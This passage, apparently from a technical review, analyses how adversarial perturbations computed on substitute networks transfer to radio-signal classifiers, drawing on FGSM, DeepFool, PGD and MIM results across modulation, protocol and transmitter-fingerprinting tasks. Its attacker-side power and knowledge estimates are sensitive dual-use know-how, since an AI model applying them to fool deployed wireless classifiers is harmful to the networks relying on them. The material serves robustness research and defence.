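FGSM, PGD and DeepFool need the classifier's gradient, which an attacker cannot compute without the defender's weights. The attacker therefore trains a substitute classifier for the same task. When a signal arrives, the attacker uses the substitute's label as its guess at the signal's true type, computes a perturbation from the substitute's gradient and transmits it. The attack succeeds only if the perturbation affects the defender's network much as it affects the substitute.

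### When the two gradients disagree

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, measure transfer by the loss that a perturbation computed on one model causes on another. They estimate this loss with the same first-order expansion that leads to FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the defender's network, as before, and ĝ the gradient of the substitute. FGSM on the substitute gives η = ε sign(ĝ), and the defender's loss rises by about

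gain = ε (g₁ sign(ĝ₁) + g₂ sign(ĝ₂) + … + g_d sign(ĝ_d))

The attacker takes the sign of each component of the perturbation from the substitute's gradient, but the resulting change in the defender's loss depends on the defender's gradient, g. Where the two gradients have the same sign, a component adds ε|gᵢ| to the loss, just as in a white-box attack. Where the signs differ, it subtracts ε|gᵢ|.

In the four-input example, the defender's gradient is (0.4, −0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. Suppose the substitute gets the third sign wrong. The attacker then transmits (0.1, −0.1, −0.1, 0.1), the four components contribute 0.04, 0.03, −0.02 and 0.01, and the loss rises by 0.06 instead of 0.10. The error reduces the gain by 0.04, twice the third component's 0.02, because that component now lowers the loss instead of raising it. A wrong first sign would have left a gain of only 0.02, and a wrong fourth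 sign a gain of 0.08. The gain therefore depends on the size of the slopes whose signs are right, not on how many signs are right. If those slopes make up a share p of the sum of the slopes' absolute values, the transferred perturbation keeps 2p − 1 of the white-box gain. Here p is 0.8, so it keeps 0.6. At p = 0.5 the gain is zero, and below that the perturbation lowers the loss, which helps the defender.

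When the input has many numbers, a perturbation made on even a poor substitute is far more effective than random noise of equal power. Suppose a window has 1,024 numbers with slopes of equal size s, and the substitute gets 60% of the signs right. The transferred perturbation then achieves a fifth of the white-box gain, or about 205εs, while random noise typically produces a change of 32εs in either direction. The attacker would need only about 52% of the signs to reach 32εs, and that change would be in the direction the attacker wants.

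A transferred perturbation that keeps 60% of the white-box gain in loss does not necessarily keep 60% of the effect on accuracy. Suppose one signal changes its label when the loss rises by 0.05 and another when it rises by 0.08. The white-box perturbation, with a gain of 0.10, changes both labels, while the transferred one, with a gain of 0.06, changes only the first. At twice the budget, the transferred perturbation gains 0.12 and changes both. A transferred perturbation with a large budget can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a white-box one even when the gradients match poorly, so tests at several budgets are a better guide to transfer than a test at one.

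### A limit on total power

If the limit applies to the perturbation's total power instead of to each component, the agreement between the networks reduces to a single angle. Let ρ be the greatest length that the perturbation may have. The best perturbation for the substitute is then ρĝ/‖ĝ‖, and Demontis and colleagues derive its effect on the defender:

gain = ρ (g · ĝ) / ‖ĝ‖ = ρ ‖g‖ cos φ

where g · ĝ is the sum of the products of matching components and φ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has ĝ = g, so the cosine is 1 and the gain is ρ‖g‖. Any other attacker keeps a fraction of this equal to the cosine. The length of ĝ cancels out, so a substitute can misjudge how steep the loss is without harming the attack, as long as it has the direction right.

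If the substitute in the example has the gradient (0.4, −0.3, −0.2, 0.1), its cosine with the true gradient is 0.22/0.30, or about 0.73. With the same energy as the FGSM perturbation, the attacker gains about 0.08, compared with 0.11 for a white-box attacker. The attacker keeps about 73% of the white-box gain, up from 60% under FGSM, because a perturbation proportional to the gradient puts less power into the third component, where the substitute is wrong.

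### Target size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues name three quantities that govern transfer, two of which are in the formula. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, sets the maximum gain of any attack, and the attacker can't influence it. (If each component of the perturbation is limited, the relevant size is the sum of the absolute slopes.) The alignment of the gradients, cos φ, determines how close a particular substitute comes to that maximum.

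The variability of the substitute's loss isn't in the formula, because it matters once the attacker takes more than one step. PGD climbs towards a peak in the substitute's loss. If a different sample of training data would have moved that peak, the defender's network probably has no peak there either, and the climb was partly wasted. The paper measures this as the variance of the substitute's loss at the attack point over many training sets drawn from the same source:

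V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

where ℓ is the loss and E the average over the training sets.

To test these ideas, the group trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the targets and a separate 5,900 for the substitutes, and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data. The models ranged from linear classifiers to a small neural network with two layers of 50 units, and each type was trained once with strong regularisation and once with weak. Regularisation penalises complexity, for example by keeping the weights small, and produces smoother functions. Strongly regularised targets had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under attack. When the gradients of two models were better aligned, transferred attacks caused more errors relative to white-box attacks. Strongly regularised models were also better substitutes on average, even when trained on only a fifth of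 the substitute data. The main findings also held for detecting Android malware.

Gradient size is useful only for comparing models of the same type. One logistic classifier had the largest gradients but wasn't the most vulnerable. Alignment doesn't have this limitation, but a researcher needs both networks to measure it, and an attacker has only the substitute. The algebra applies to I/Q samples as well as to pixels. The experimental findings, including the advantage of smoother substitutes, come from digit and malware classifiers much smaller than the Arizona group's recurrent classifier.

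The attack method also affects transfer. Demontis and colleagues maximize the loss within the perturbation budget, because earlier work had found that inputs which a substitute mislabels with high confidence transfer better. DeepFool instead stops just past the substitute's decision boundary, so a defender's classifier whose boundary lies slightly further out still gives the right label. DeepFool's small perturbations are an advantage in a white-box attack but should be a disadvantage in transfer, unless the attacker lengthens them.

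### Why separately trained networks agree

The attack uses a classifier's gradients with respect to its input, and separately trained networks can have similar input gradients even when their weights are very different. For example, swapping two filters in a layer, along with their outgoing connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. This doesn't explain why training leads different networks to similar functions, including in directions that the training signals hardly explore.

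*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) lists ten theories of transfer, all tested on images. Several overlap, but three give different reasons for the agreement. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier and so have similar slopes. Evidence that image networks are markedly non-linear along the FGSM direction counts against a strict version of this theory. Another theory holds that harmful perturbations fill a large, high-dimensional region, so the regions of two networks overlap even when their most harmful directions differ. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a modest majority of correct signs is enough.

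The third theory is that the cause lies in the training data, which contains patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can erase or reverse. Any network trained on the data is likely to learn these patterns, called non-robust features, whatever its architecture. In the Arizona protocol set, where each protocol appears in only one configuration, different networks could easily rely on the same narrow cues.

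The theories imply different things about what an attacker needs to know. If the agreement comes from the data, an attacker who trains on similar signals should lose little by guessing the layers wrong. If it comes from similar designs, the layers should matter much more. The image evidence does not settle this, partly because much of it comes from easy tests. Djilani and colleagues point out that the work behind the theories used large perturbation budgets and undefended targets. They cite LGV, one of the strongest transfer attacks, whose success rate drops from 87.39% to 2.17% against a defence published in 2020. The theories may explain transfer between ordinary networks but predict transfer to defended ones poorly.

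### How attackers improve transfer

A perturbation can fit its substitute too closely, much as a student can memorise the answers to one exam. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, turn this idea into an inequality. In simplified form,

failure on unknown targets ≤ failure on the substitutes + sharpness + discrepancy + sampling error + a constant

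Failure is how far a perturbation falls short of fooling the networks, on average. Sharpness is how much worse the attack on the substitutes becomes if the perturbed input shifts slightly in the worst direction. The discrepancy measures how differently substitutes and targets respond to inputs that already fool the substitutes. The sampling error falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of substitutes. The attacker can't calculate the discrepancy without the target, so they can use the inequality to see what helps, but not to predict a success rate.

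Zheng and colleagues group earlier methods from image research by how they help a perturbation transfer. Some reduce sharpness by looking for a flat solution, where the attack still works after a small shift. Switching from the substitute to the defender's network resembles such a shift, so a flat solution is more likely to keep working. Other methods randomly resize, pad, rescale or mix the image before each gradient calculation. This has an effect similar to training many slightly different substitutes but takes little computation. For I/Q samples, the natural counterparts would be small time shifts and phase rotations.

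Their own attack combines a flat solution with a varied set of substitutes. The substitutes fall into four groups, made up of convolutional and transformer-like networks, each with either ordinary or robust training. The attack uses several sets of weights saved during training from each group. For every substitute, it first finds the small additional change that weakens the perturbation most, then improves the perturbation from that weakened position. They compared it with 23 earlier attacks on two image datasets and report significantly higher success rates.

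*Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) found that perturbations work better on other networks when the substitute is robustly trained, meaning that it learned from perturbed inputs, even though this training makes the substitute itself harder to mislead. The study used four small image networks as substitutes and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and a robustly trained version, and tested every pair on 2,000 images. Perturbations from ordinary substitutes reduced the average accuracy of ordinary targets to 32.88%, while those from robust substitutes reduced it to 26.58%. The difference was much larger for robust targets, whose average accuracy was 48.09% with ordinary substitutes and 13.16% with robust ones.

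The gap between the training and attack budgets partly explains the size of the last figure. Awad and colleagues trained their robust networks against perturbations of 2 intensity levels out of 255 and attacked them with 16. One of these networks, DenseNet121, fell from 63.5% accuracy to 8.1% under white-box PGD with a budget of 5, so it had little robustness left at 16. Djilani and colleagues tested recent defences at a budget of 4 and found a smaller benefit, with robust substitutes raising success rates by 6.49 percentage points on average. Both studies found that robust substitutes help the attacker, but the smaller figure is the better guide to defences attacked near the budget they were designed for.

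The result also bears on why perturbations transfer. If networks shared only fragile patterns, robust training should make a substitute worse, because it discourages reliance on those patterns. Awad and colleagues suggest that robust training makes networks rely on broader features that most other networks also use. Their maps of which pixels matter highlighted an ostrich's head, body and legs for the robust version of a network, and feather texture and patches of background for the ordinary version. A few such pictures make the explanation plausible, but they don't test it. It is also unclear what would correspond to a head or a leg in a window of I/Q samples.

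### How many substitutes help in radio

Using several substitutes helps, but only up to a limit. Suppose that every network's gradient, including the defender's, has a common part that holds a quarter of its energy and a private part unrelated to any other network's. The gradient of one substitute then has a cosine similarity of 0.25 with the defender's. If the attacker averages the gradients of several substitutes, the common parts add up while the private parts tend to cancel. Four substitutes raise the cosine to 0.38, ten to 0.44 and fourteen to 0.45. It cannot exceed 0.50 however many substitutes the attacker uses, because their gradients contain no information about the defender's private part.

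Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, observed a similar pattern in simulated radio links. In an end-to-end autoencoder radio, the transmitter and receiver are two halves of one neural network, trained together. The transmitter turns each possible message into a short series of complex numbers, and the receiver identifies which message was sent. Because the receiver classifies messages rather than modulations, an attack that fools it causes errors in the received messages. The attacker knows how many bits each message carries, how many complex numbers the radio sends for it and what kind of channel it uses. The attacker has no access to either half of the target network, so it doesn't know the transmitted waveforms, and it can't send the target test inputs.

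The group trained complete substitute radios and looked for a universal perturbation. It used a genetic search, which keeps a population of candidate patterns, recombines and mutates them, and retains those that cause the most decoding errors. The search yields one best pattern for each substitute, and the attacker then transmits the direction that aligns most closely with all of them. The group compared a joint search over all substitutes with separate searches. With a signal energy per bit 14 dB above the noise density, the target decoded these shares of messages wrongly:

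| Substitutes | Joint search | Separate searches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006% | 0.007% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.40% | 0.86% |
| 14 | 1.40% | 0.87% |

Going from one substitute to ten multiplied the errors by more than 200, and adding four more barely increased them. At 7 dB, where noise itself causes more errors, the joint search reached an error rate of 3.2% with four substitutes and 5.8% with either ten or fourteen. An older attack given as many substitutes did almost as well, so at this noise level the number of substitutes mattered more than the search method.

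In a separate test, Ho and colleagues computed a perturbation on one fully connected radio and applied it unchanged to four other designs, at a quarter of the signal's power. Errors rose from about 2.5% to between 7.4% and 8.0% for three fully connected variants, and from 2.4% to 8.7% for a convolutional one. Random noise of that strength would have caused some of the increase. Still, the convolutional design, which was least like the substitute, had the largest increase, and this favours theories that attribute transfer to a shared task or shared data rather than to similar layers.

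The levelling-off at ten may not hold for other sets of substitutes. All of the group's substitutes had the same fully connected design and differed mainly in their random starts, so an eleventh was likely to add little new. By Zheng and colleagues' reasoning, substitutes with different designs and kinds of training should keep helping beyond that point, but their evidence comes from images.

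## Not knowing the weights, the layers or the network type

For each attack from A1 to A4, the Arizona group trained a substitute on the defender's own data and measured how much damage the perturbations did. The defender was the main recurrent classifier, with layers of 512, 256 and 128 units. The A1 substitute has the same layers, the A2 substitute has layers of 256, 512 and 128 units, and the A3 substitute has only the first two layers. The A4 substitute is the group's convolutional classifier.

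### FGSM against the recurrent classifier

Krunz and colleagues report accuracy after FGSM attacks at three budgets. The percentages in brackets, calculated from their figures, are the retained effect, which is an attack's accuracy loss as a share of the white-box attack's loss at the same budget. At ε = 0.15, for example, accuracy is 91.38% under random noise and 28.74% under the white-box attack, a loss of 62.64 points. A4 causes a loss of 32.72 points, so it retains 52% of the effect.

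| Interference | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.15 | ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise of equal power | 91.73% | 91.38% | 90.51% |
| White-box | 62.03% (100%) | 28.74% (100%) | 10.79% (100%) |
| A1: weights unknown | 63.47% (95%) | 31.85% (95%) | 16.02% (93%) |
| A2: layer sizes also unknown | 84.24% (25%) | 49.83% (66%) | 21.36% (87%) |
| A3: layer structure also unknown | 82.72% (30%) | 48.49% (68%) | 19.79% (89%) |
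| A4: network type also unknown | 83.83% (27%) | 58.66% (52%) | 42.31% (60%) |

(The 2024 paper gives 10.97% for the white-box attack at ε = 0.25, a difference too small to matter.)

Keeping the trained weights secret does little to weaken an attacker who has the classifier's design and training data. It raises the classifier's accuracy under attack by only 1.4 to 5.2 points. Secret weights are therefore poor protection for a classifier with a published design and a public dataset, such as VT-CNN2 trained on RML2016.10a, because anyone can repeat the training. Krunz and his co-authors attribute the result to the fact that two networks with the same hyperparameters share most of their properties even when they start from different seeds.

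The largest drop in the table comes at the next level, where two layers exchange sizes and the retained effect at ε = 0.05 falls from 95% to 25%. Removing a layer or switching to a convolutional network doesn't weaken the attack further, and A2, A3 and A4 all leave between 82% and 85% accuracy. At this budget, an attacker with the exact design does almost as well as one with the weights, but getting the design wrong in any of these three ways removes most of the effect.

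Such a large drop is surprising here, because a new random start changes every weight in the network and hardly matters, while exchanging two layer sizes appears to matter a great deal. Sampling error in the test set can't explain a gap of 21 points. The group tested on 30% of about 15,000 windows, and if those 4,500 windows were independent, the standard error of each accuracy would be less than one point. The windows overlap heavily, so the true error is larger, but not by enough. Variation between training runs is a more likely source of error. If the A2 substitute learned an unusual function, or the A1 substitute learned one unusually close to the defender's, the gap would reflect luck as well as network design. The papers give one accuracy for each attack and budget, with no spread over repeated training, so the size of this drop is much less certain than a reader would assume from the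 decimal places.

### What missing knowledge costs in power

As the budget grows, the less informed attacks get closer to the white-box attack in effect. Between ε = 0.05 and ε = 0.25, the retained effect of A2 rises from 25% to 87%, and that of A4 from 27% to 60%. Part of this gain is real, because a stronger perturbation can change a label even if many of its components point the wrong way. But part of it arises because the white-box attack has little accuracy left to remove. Its effect levels off above ε = 0.2, so the other attacks can gain on it even if they are no better matched to the defender's network.

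Comparing the power that each attacker needs for the same damage avoids this problem. At ε = 0.15, A4 reduces accuracy to 58.66%. The white-box attack reduces it to 62.03% at ε = 0.05 and 44.49% at ε = 0.10, so by linear interpolation it would reach 58.66% at about ε = 0.06. The A4 attacker therefore needs about 2.5 times the amplitude, or 8 dB more power. The same calculation gives about 7 dB at both ε = 0.20, where Zhang and colleagues measured 48.35% for A4, and ε = 0.25.

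By this measure, an attacker who doesn't know the network type needs a fairly stable five to six times the power of a white-box attacker. For A2 and A3, the extra power needed falls from about 5 dB (three times the power) at ε = 0.15 to about 3 dB (twice the power) at ε = 0.25. For A1, it is less than 1 dB at ε = 0.15. These figures are approximate because accuracy doesn't fall in a straight line between the measured values of ε. The extra power could be higher at ε = 0.05, but calculating it would require white-box results for weaker perturbations.

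An attacker who guesses the design wrong can usually compensate by transmitting more power, if that power is available and doesn't reveal the attack. At ε = 0.25, close to the group's 10 dB threshold for a hidden perturbation, A2 and A3 push accuracy well below the 33% expected from guessing, but A4 still leaves 42.31%. A white-box attacker does nearly as much damage as A4 at only ε = 0.10, with an SPR of 18.11 dB. If the defender can detect any perturbation stronger than the 10 dB threshold, keeping the network type secret does protect the classifier, though accuracy is still less than half of what it is under random noise of the same power.

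### The convolutional classifier and the modulation data

When the defender used the convolutional protocol classifier, A1 again came closest to the white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues took this to mean, in 2021 and again in 2024, that the numbers of layers and filters matter more for a convolutional network than for a recurrent one.

The modulation results make that hard to accept as a general rule. VT-CNN2 is also convolutional, and on RML2016.10a at ε = 0.001 the group found that A1 and A2 were almost as damaging as white-box FGSM. The attack weakened clearly only at A3 and A4, where it still did more damage than AWGN of equal power. Wrong layer sizes therefore weakened the attack far more against the recurrent protocol classifier than against VT-CNN2.

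Zhang and his co-authors conclude that an attack can weaken sharply once the attacker's knowledge falls below a certain level. Both sets of results fit this conclusion, but the level differs between them. The two experiments used different data as well as different networks, and the modulation dataset is much larger and more varied than the protocol dataset. Perhaps training on a larger, more varied dataset leads networks with different layer sizes to learn more similar functions. Testing this would require varying the data while keeping the networks fixed.

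### Why DeepFool loses the most

DeepFool was the group's most effective attack for its power when the attacker knew the weights, but it did less damage than FGSM at every level of knowledge that excluded them. The 2024 figures are for the recurrent protocol classifier, with FGSM at ε = 0.20, where FGSM's power is closest to that of white-box DeepFool.

| Attack | Accuracy left by FGSM (SPR 12.10 dB) | Accuracy left by DeepFool | SPR of DeepFool |
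|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 12.82% | 8.13% | 12.12 dB |
| A1 | 19.69% | 38.42% | 11.16 dB |
| A2 | 34.78% | 61.87% | 11.41 dB |
| A3 | 35.56% | 57.99% | 10.22 dB |
| A4 | 48.35% | 76.97% | 20.00 dB |

When the substitute and the defender's network start from different random weights, the defender's accuracy rises by about 7 points under FGSM and about 30 under DeepFool. DeepFool is probably affected more because it stops just past the substitute's decision boundary. If the defender's boundary were a little closer half the time and a little further away the other half, about half of the perturbations would stop short of it, even if they all pointed in exactly the right direction. The A1 result is close to this, since DeepFool lowered accuracy from about 91% to 38%, changing a little over half of the labels that had been correct.

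FGSM gives every window the same energy. In a white-box attack, any energy beyond what is needed to cross the classifier's decision boundary is wasted, but when the attacker has the boundary slightly wrong, that surplus can still push the signal across it.

Zhang and colleagues instead explain that DeepFool's estimates of which boundary is nearest are partly wrong when it runs on a substitute model, and that the errors can grow as the algorithm repeats its steps. In their explanation, the perturbation points in the wrong direction, whereas in the first explanation it points in the right direction but is too short. An attacker could fix a short perturbation by lengthening it, but that wouldn't fix a wrong direction. The group used the perturbations at the length DeepFool returned, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

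DeepFool has no budget, so its power varies from row to row, which affects its comparison with FGSM. In A1, A2 and A3, it used more power than FGSM but reduced accuracy less. A3 is the fairest comparison because DeepFool's SPR of 10.22 dB almost equals FGSM's at ε = 0.25. Accuracy there was 57.99% under DeepFool and 19.79% under FGSM.

For A4, Zhang and his co-authors write that DeepFool again had a lower SPR than FGSM, but their figures show the opposite. DeepFool's SPR was 20.00 dB, and its perturbation had only about a sixth of the power of FGSM's. An FGSM perturbation that weak would have a budget of about 0.08, and linear interpolation between the measured results at 0.05 and 0.15 gives a remaining accuracy of about 76%. DeepFool left 76.97%. The two methods therefore perform about the same at equal power, and the apparent gap of 29 points comes almost entirely from the difference in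 power.

The substitute is probably the cause of the low power. Once ε exceeded 0.1, the convolutional classifier was the easiest of the four protocol classifiers to mislead, which means that many of its windows lie close to a decision boundary. DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, so it produces only a small perturbation against this classifier. The recurrent classifier is harder to mislead and still labels the perturbed signal correctly. An attacker who uses DeepFool on an easily misled substitute will therefore underestimate the power needed against the real target.

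DeepFool shows the same weakness on the modulation data. At an SNR of 16 dB, the white-box attack reduced VT-CNN2's accuracy to 17.32% at an SPR of 15.74 dB. In A1, accuracy was 43.70% at almost the same SPR, 15.65 dB. FGSM lost hardly any effectiveness in A1, so the substitute's gradients must have been good enough for an attack. Accuracy was 46.64% in A2 and 47.17% in A3, but A3 used three times the power of A2, and its SPR of 8.34 dB was outside the group's own limit for a hidden perturbation. In A4, which used a recurrent substitute, accuracy was 63.23%, about 20 points lower than without an attack. Zhang and colleagues report that even in this case DeepFool lowered accuracy by about 15 points more than AWGN of similar power.

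### PGD and other repeated methods

The Arizona tests of PGD with substitutes are less informative. On the protocol data, with twenty steps of size 0.1, the order was much the same as for FGSM. A1 came close to the white-box attack, while A2 and A3 were weaker and similar to each other. On the modulation data, A1 and A2 again stayed close to the white-box attack, and A3 and A4 fell behind. But the oversized steps in that test probably weakened PGD, and a better-tuned version might transfer quite differently.

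Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Threats of Adversarial Attacks in DNN-Based Modulation Recognition*, compared one-step and repeated methods directly. Their defender used a modified VT-CNN2 on RML2016.10a. The attacker without access to the network trained a substitute of a different design, using labels obtained by querying the defender's classifier. Lin and his co-authors tried FGSM, PGD and two other repeated methods. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without a random starting point. The momentum iterative method (MIM) adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones:

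gₜ₊₁ = μ gₜ + ∇L(xₜ, y; θ) / ‖∇L(xₜ, y; θ)‖₁

Here μ sets how much of the earlier sum is kept, and the division gives every new gradient the same total size. The attacker steps along the sign of gₜ₊₁, so one unusual gradient can't change the direction much.

In the white-box tests, the three iterative methods (BIM, PGD and MIM) left the classifier about 10 points less accurate than FGSM did, averaged over noise levels. This advantage disappeared when the attacker had only a substitute network. At ε = 0.002 and SNRs above 0 dB, FGSM and MIM did more damage than BIM and PGD. At ε = 0.001, all four methods did similarly little damage. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to the iterative methods' constant use of gradients, which in this case come from the substitute instead of the target network. Momentum keeps MIM from following every local detail of the substitute, which would explain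 why it works better than BIM and PGD.

DeepFool and PGD both adapt closely to the network the attacker runs them on, and both lost their advantage over FGSM when that network was a substitute. A defender who tests a classifier with transferred perturbations may therefore find that FGSM, the crudest of the methods, gives a more severe test than the strongest white-box method. MIM is worth including too.

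Lin and his co-authors assumed, based on earlier work, that a substitute's layers, sizes and type have a limited effect on transfer, and they chose their substitute accordingly. The Arizona results support this assumption for VT-CNN2 with the wrong layer sizes, but not for A3, A4 or the recurrent protocol classifier. A poorly matched substitute could therefore explain part of the weakness that Lin and his co-authors found in their black-box attacks.

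### What the four levels represent

A3 sometimes does more damage than A2, although its attacker is assumed to know less. With FGSM, the two are nearly tied. A3 leads by 1.3 to 1.6 points at the three budgets in the 2022 table, and A2 leads by 0.8 points at ε = 0.20. Differences this small could easily come from the test sample or a single training run. With DeepFool on the protocol data, A3 leads by almost 4 points, but it used about 30% more power.

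Another possible explanation is how the group built the substitutes. The A3 attacker doesn't know the layer sizes, yet its substitute's two recurrent layers are the same sizes as the defender's first two. The A2 substitute has the right number of layers, but its first two are the wrong size. The A3 substitute is therefore closer to the defender's design in the sizes of those layers, though further from it in the number of layers.

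Evidence from images also suggests that a substitute closer in size to the target isn't always better. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability through Block Stretch and Shrink* (2025) compares several substitutes for an attack that transforms the image before calculating gradients. The 18-layer convolutional network ResNet-18 gave higher success rates than the 101-layer ResNet-101 against several targets, including some with 50 layers or more. An attacker who learned that the defender used a deep network might well do better to train a shallow substitute anyway.

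The shared training data are a more serious limitation. If the A4 substitute and the defender's network rely on the same peculiarities of those windows, the perturbation will transfer for reasons unrelated to the design. The attack retains 27% to 60% of its effect when only the network type is wrong, but this range is not an estimate of what an outsider could do.

### Recognising individual transmitters

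Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested more combinations of networks than the Arizona group, though on a different task. Radio fingerprinting identifies an individual device from small flaws in its hardware, such as a slight error in its carrier frequency. They recorded ten transmitters that use LoRa, a low-power radio technology for sensors. Their classifiers take a processed spectrogram, which shows how the signal's energy is spread over time and frequency, instead of I/Q samples. They computed a universal perturbation with DeepFool and added it directly to the spectrogram.

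The six networks belong to three families: convolutional, LSTM and GRU (gated recurrent unit, a simpler relative of LSTM). CNN2 is CNN1 with two fewer convolutional layers. The first layer has 256 units in LSTM1 and GRU1, and 128 in LSTM2 and GRU2. Each row below shows the share of packets that one defender mislabelled for each network the attacker used to make the perturbation.

| Defender | Made on CNN1 | Made on CNN2 | Made on LSTM1 | Made on LSTM2 | Made on GRU1 | Made on GRU2 |
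|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN1 | 90% | 52.3% | 68.4% | 78.5% | 78% | 86.8% |
| CNN2 | 57.4% | 89.9% | 66.8% | 49.4% | 72.9% | 87.1% |
| LSTM1 | 81.2% | 86.1% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90.1% |
| LSTM2 | 80.2% | 80.4% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU1 | 74.2% | 74.5% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| GRU2 | 64.6% | 68.5% | 90.1% | 87.2% | 90% | 90% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that a perturbation is especially likely to work when the substitute belongs to the same broad family as the defender's network. Their results for recurrent networks fit this conclusion, since nearly every perturbation made on an LSTM or GRU network reached a 90% success rate on the others. That is the highest rate this attack can achieve, because a strong universal perturbation makes the classifier give every packet the same label, and with ten devices that label is right a tenth of the time. The figures therefore can't show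 whether an LSTM substitute is any worse than the real GRU network.

The results for the convolutional networks contradict the conclusion. CNN2 is CNN1 without two of its layers, yet it was the worst of the five substitutes for attacking CNN1, with a success rate of 52.3%. All four recurrent substitutes did better, and GRU2 reached 86.8%. By the Arizona labels, an A4 attack was much stronger than an A3 attack on the same defender. Differences in power might explain this. The table doesn't give the strength of each perturbation, and a substitute that is hard to mislead may have produced a stronger one. Even so, the results count against the idea that an attacker must match the type of the defender's network.

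The direction of transfer also matters. A perturbation from CNN1 fooled LSTM1 81.2% of the time, but one from LSTM1 fooled CNN1 only 68.4% of the time. A4 needs a separate test for each direction, and the retained effects calculated for a convolutional substitute against a recurrent defender don't apply when the two are swapped.

In another test, the attacker had neither the defender's recordings nor its exact design, and the perturbation still misled LSTM1 on 88.2% of packets at an SPR of 30 dB. In the hardest test, the attacker trained GRU1 on one group of ten devices and attacked CNN1, which was trained on another group. The attacker also missed the start of each packet because it first had to detect the transmission and synchronise with it. At an SPR of 18 dB, CNN1 mislabelled 81.7% of packets, compared with about 0.4% under random noise. These ratios refer to power in the spectrogram,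 so they can't be compared with the SPRs of perturbations added to I/Q samples. It is also uncertain whether a transmitter could produce the required change in the spectrogram.

Ma and his co-authors tested FGSM and PGD only as white-box attacks. They argue that each perturbation depends on its own input, which an attacker without full knowledge doesn't have. This conflates knowledge of the network with knowledge of the input signal. The Arizona attackers in A1 to A4 lack the network but have the current signal, and FGSM works for them, with varying success.

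### Transformers

Newer modulation classifiers often use transformers, which divide the signal into short pieces and calculate how strongly each piece should influence the others. In *Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices*, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2025) use two transformers, a large one with four encoder layers and about 802,000 parameters, and a compact one with two layers and about 231,000. They report that perturbations transfer between different architectures and present their defence partly as protection against this. The two transformers differ in size and depth but not in type, so transfer between them corresponds to A2 or A3 rather than A4.

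Image research gives some idea of how well an attack might transfer from a convolutional network to a transformer. *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tests attacks that alter only some of an image's pixels. A version of PGD that changed 10% of them misled the convolutional substitute, ResNet-50, every time, but misled five transformers only 6.85% of the time on average. The best earlier method designed for transfer reached 9.08%, and the paper's own addition raised this to 13.45%. Sparse attacks are unusually hard to transfer, so an FGSM perturbation, which changes every input value, should transfer better.

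*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) tested how well attacks transfer in both directions between Inception-v3, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer. Every attack method was markedly less successful from the convolutional network to the transformer than in the other direction. If the same holds for radio signals, a defender who replaces a convolutional classifier with a transformer would gain some protection from attackers who still use convolutional substitutes, but would lose it once those attackers trained a transformer of their own.

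## Not having the defender's training data

The attackers in A1 to A4 know progressively less about the defender's network, but all of them train their substitutes on the defender's windows. An outsider is unlikely to have these windows. It can record its own training set from the same transmitters, but the recordings will not match the defender's.

### One transmission, two recordings

Krunz and colleagues point out that radio research differs from image research here because the attacker and the defender receive each transmission through different channels. Their recordings carry the same bits but have different sample values.

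Even a constant phase difference between the channels can ruin a perturbation. Suppose the attacker's recordings match the defender's except that every sample is rotated by an angle φ. Suppose also that the attacker's network is identical to the defender's and gives the same scores when the whole signal is rotated. The gradient still rotates with the signal, so the attacker computes the defender's gradient rotated by φ. If the attacker transmits in proportion to that gradient and the perturbation arrives unchanged, it keeps a fraction cos φ of the white-box gain. It loses 13% of the gain at 30°, half at 60° and all of it at 90°, and beyond 90° it helps the defender.

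In this example the attacker's copy of the network is perfect, and the attack loses effectiveness only because the perturbation is computed on the wrong copy of the signal. An attacker who trains on its own recordings usually also ends up with a different network, because the training data is different. An experiment in which the attacker uses its own received signals both to train the network and to compute the perturbation measures the combined effect of the two problems.

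### Atr: the same bits with different noise

The Arizona group's Atr attack tests a much milder difference in reception, with no fading or change of phase. Both parties receive the same bits through AWGN channels at an SNR of 15 dB, and only the random draw of the noise differs.

At 15 dB, the noise has about 3% of the signal's power. The difference between two independent noise draws has about 6%, which is 12 dB below the signal, so the attacker's and the defender's copies of a window have a correlation of about 0.97. The attacker also knows which protocol each of its recorded windows belongs to, whereas a real eavesdropper would have to work that out.

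Krunz and colleagues report the following accuracies for FGSM against the main recurrent classifier. The retained effects, calculated from their figures, compare Atr with A1, where the attacker lacks only the weights.

| Budget | Accuracy left by Atr | Retained effect of Atr | Retained effect of A1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.05 | 85.98% | 19% | 95% |
| ε = 0.15 | 46.97% | 71% | 95% |
| ε = 0.25 | 33.22% | 72% | 93% |

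At the smallest budget, Atr does less damage than any other attack, including A4, whose attacker has the wrong type of network. At ε = 0.15, it does more damage than A2, A3 and A4. At ε = 0.25, it again does less damage than A2 and A3 but still does more than A4. An accuracy of 33.22% is no worse than guessing.

Measured in power, the loss is moderate at the two larger budgets. By linear interpolation, a white-box attacker would need a budget of about 0.09 to match Atr at 0.15, and about 0.14 to match it at 0.25. The Atr attacker therefore needs about 4 dB more power in the first case and 5 dB more in the second, or roughly two and a half to three and a half times as much.

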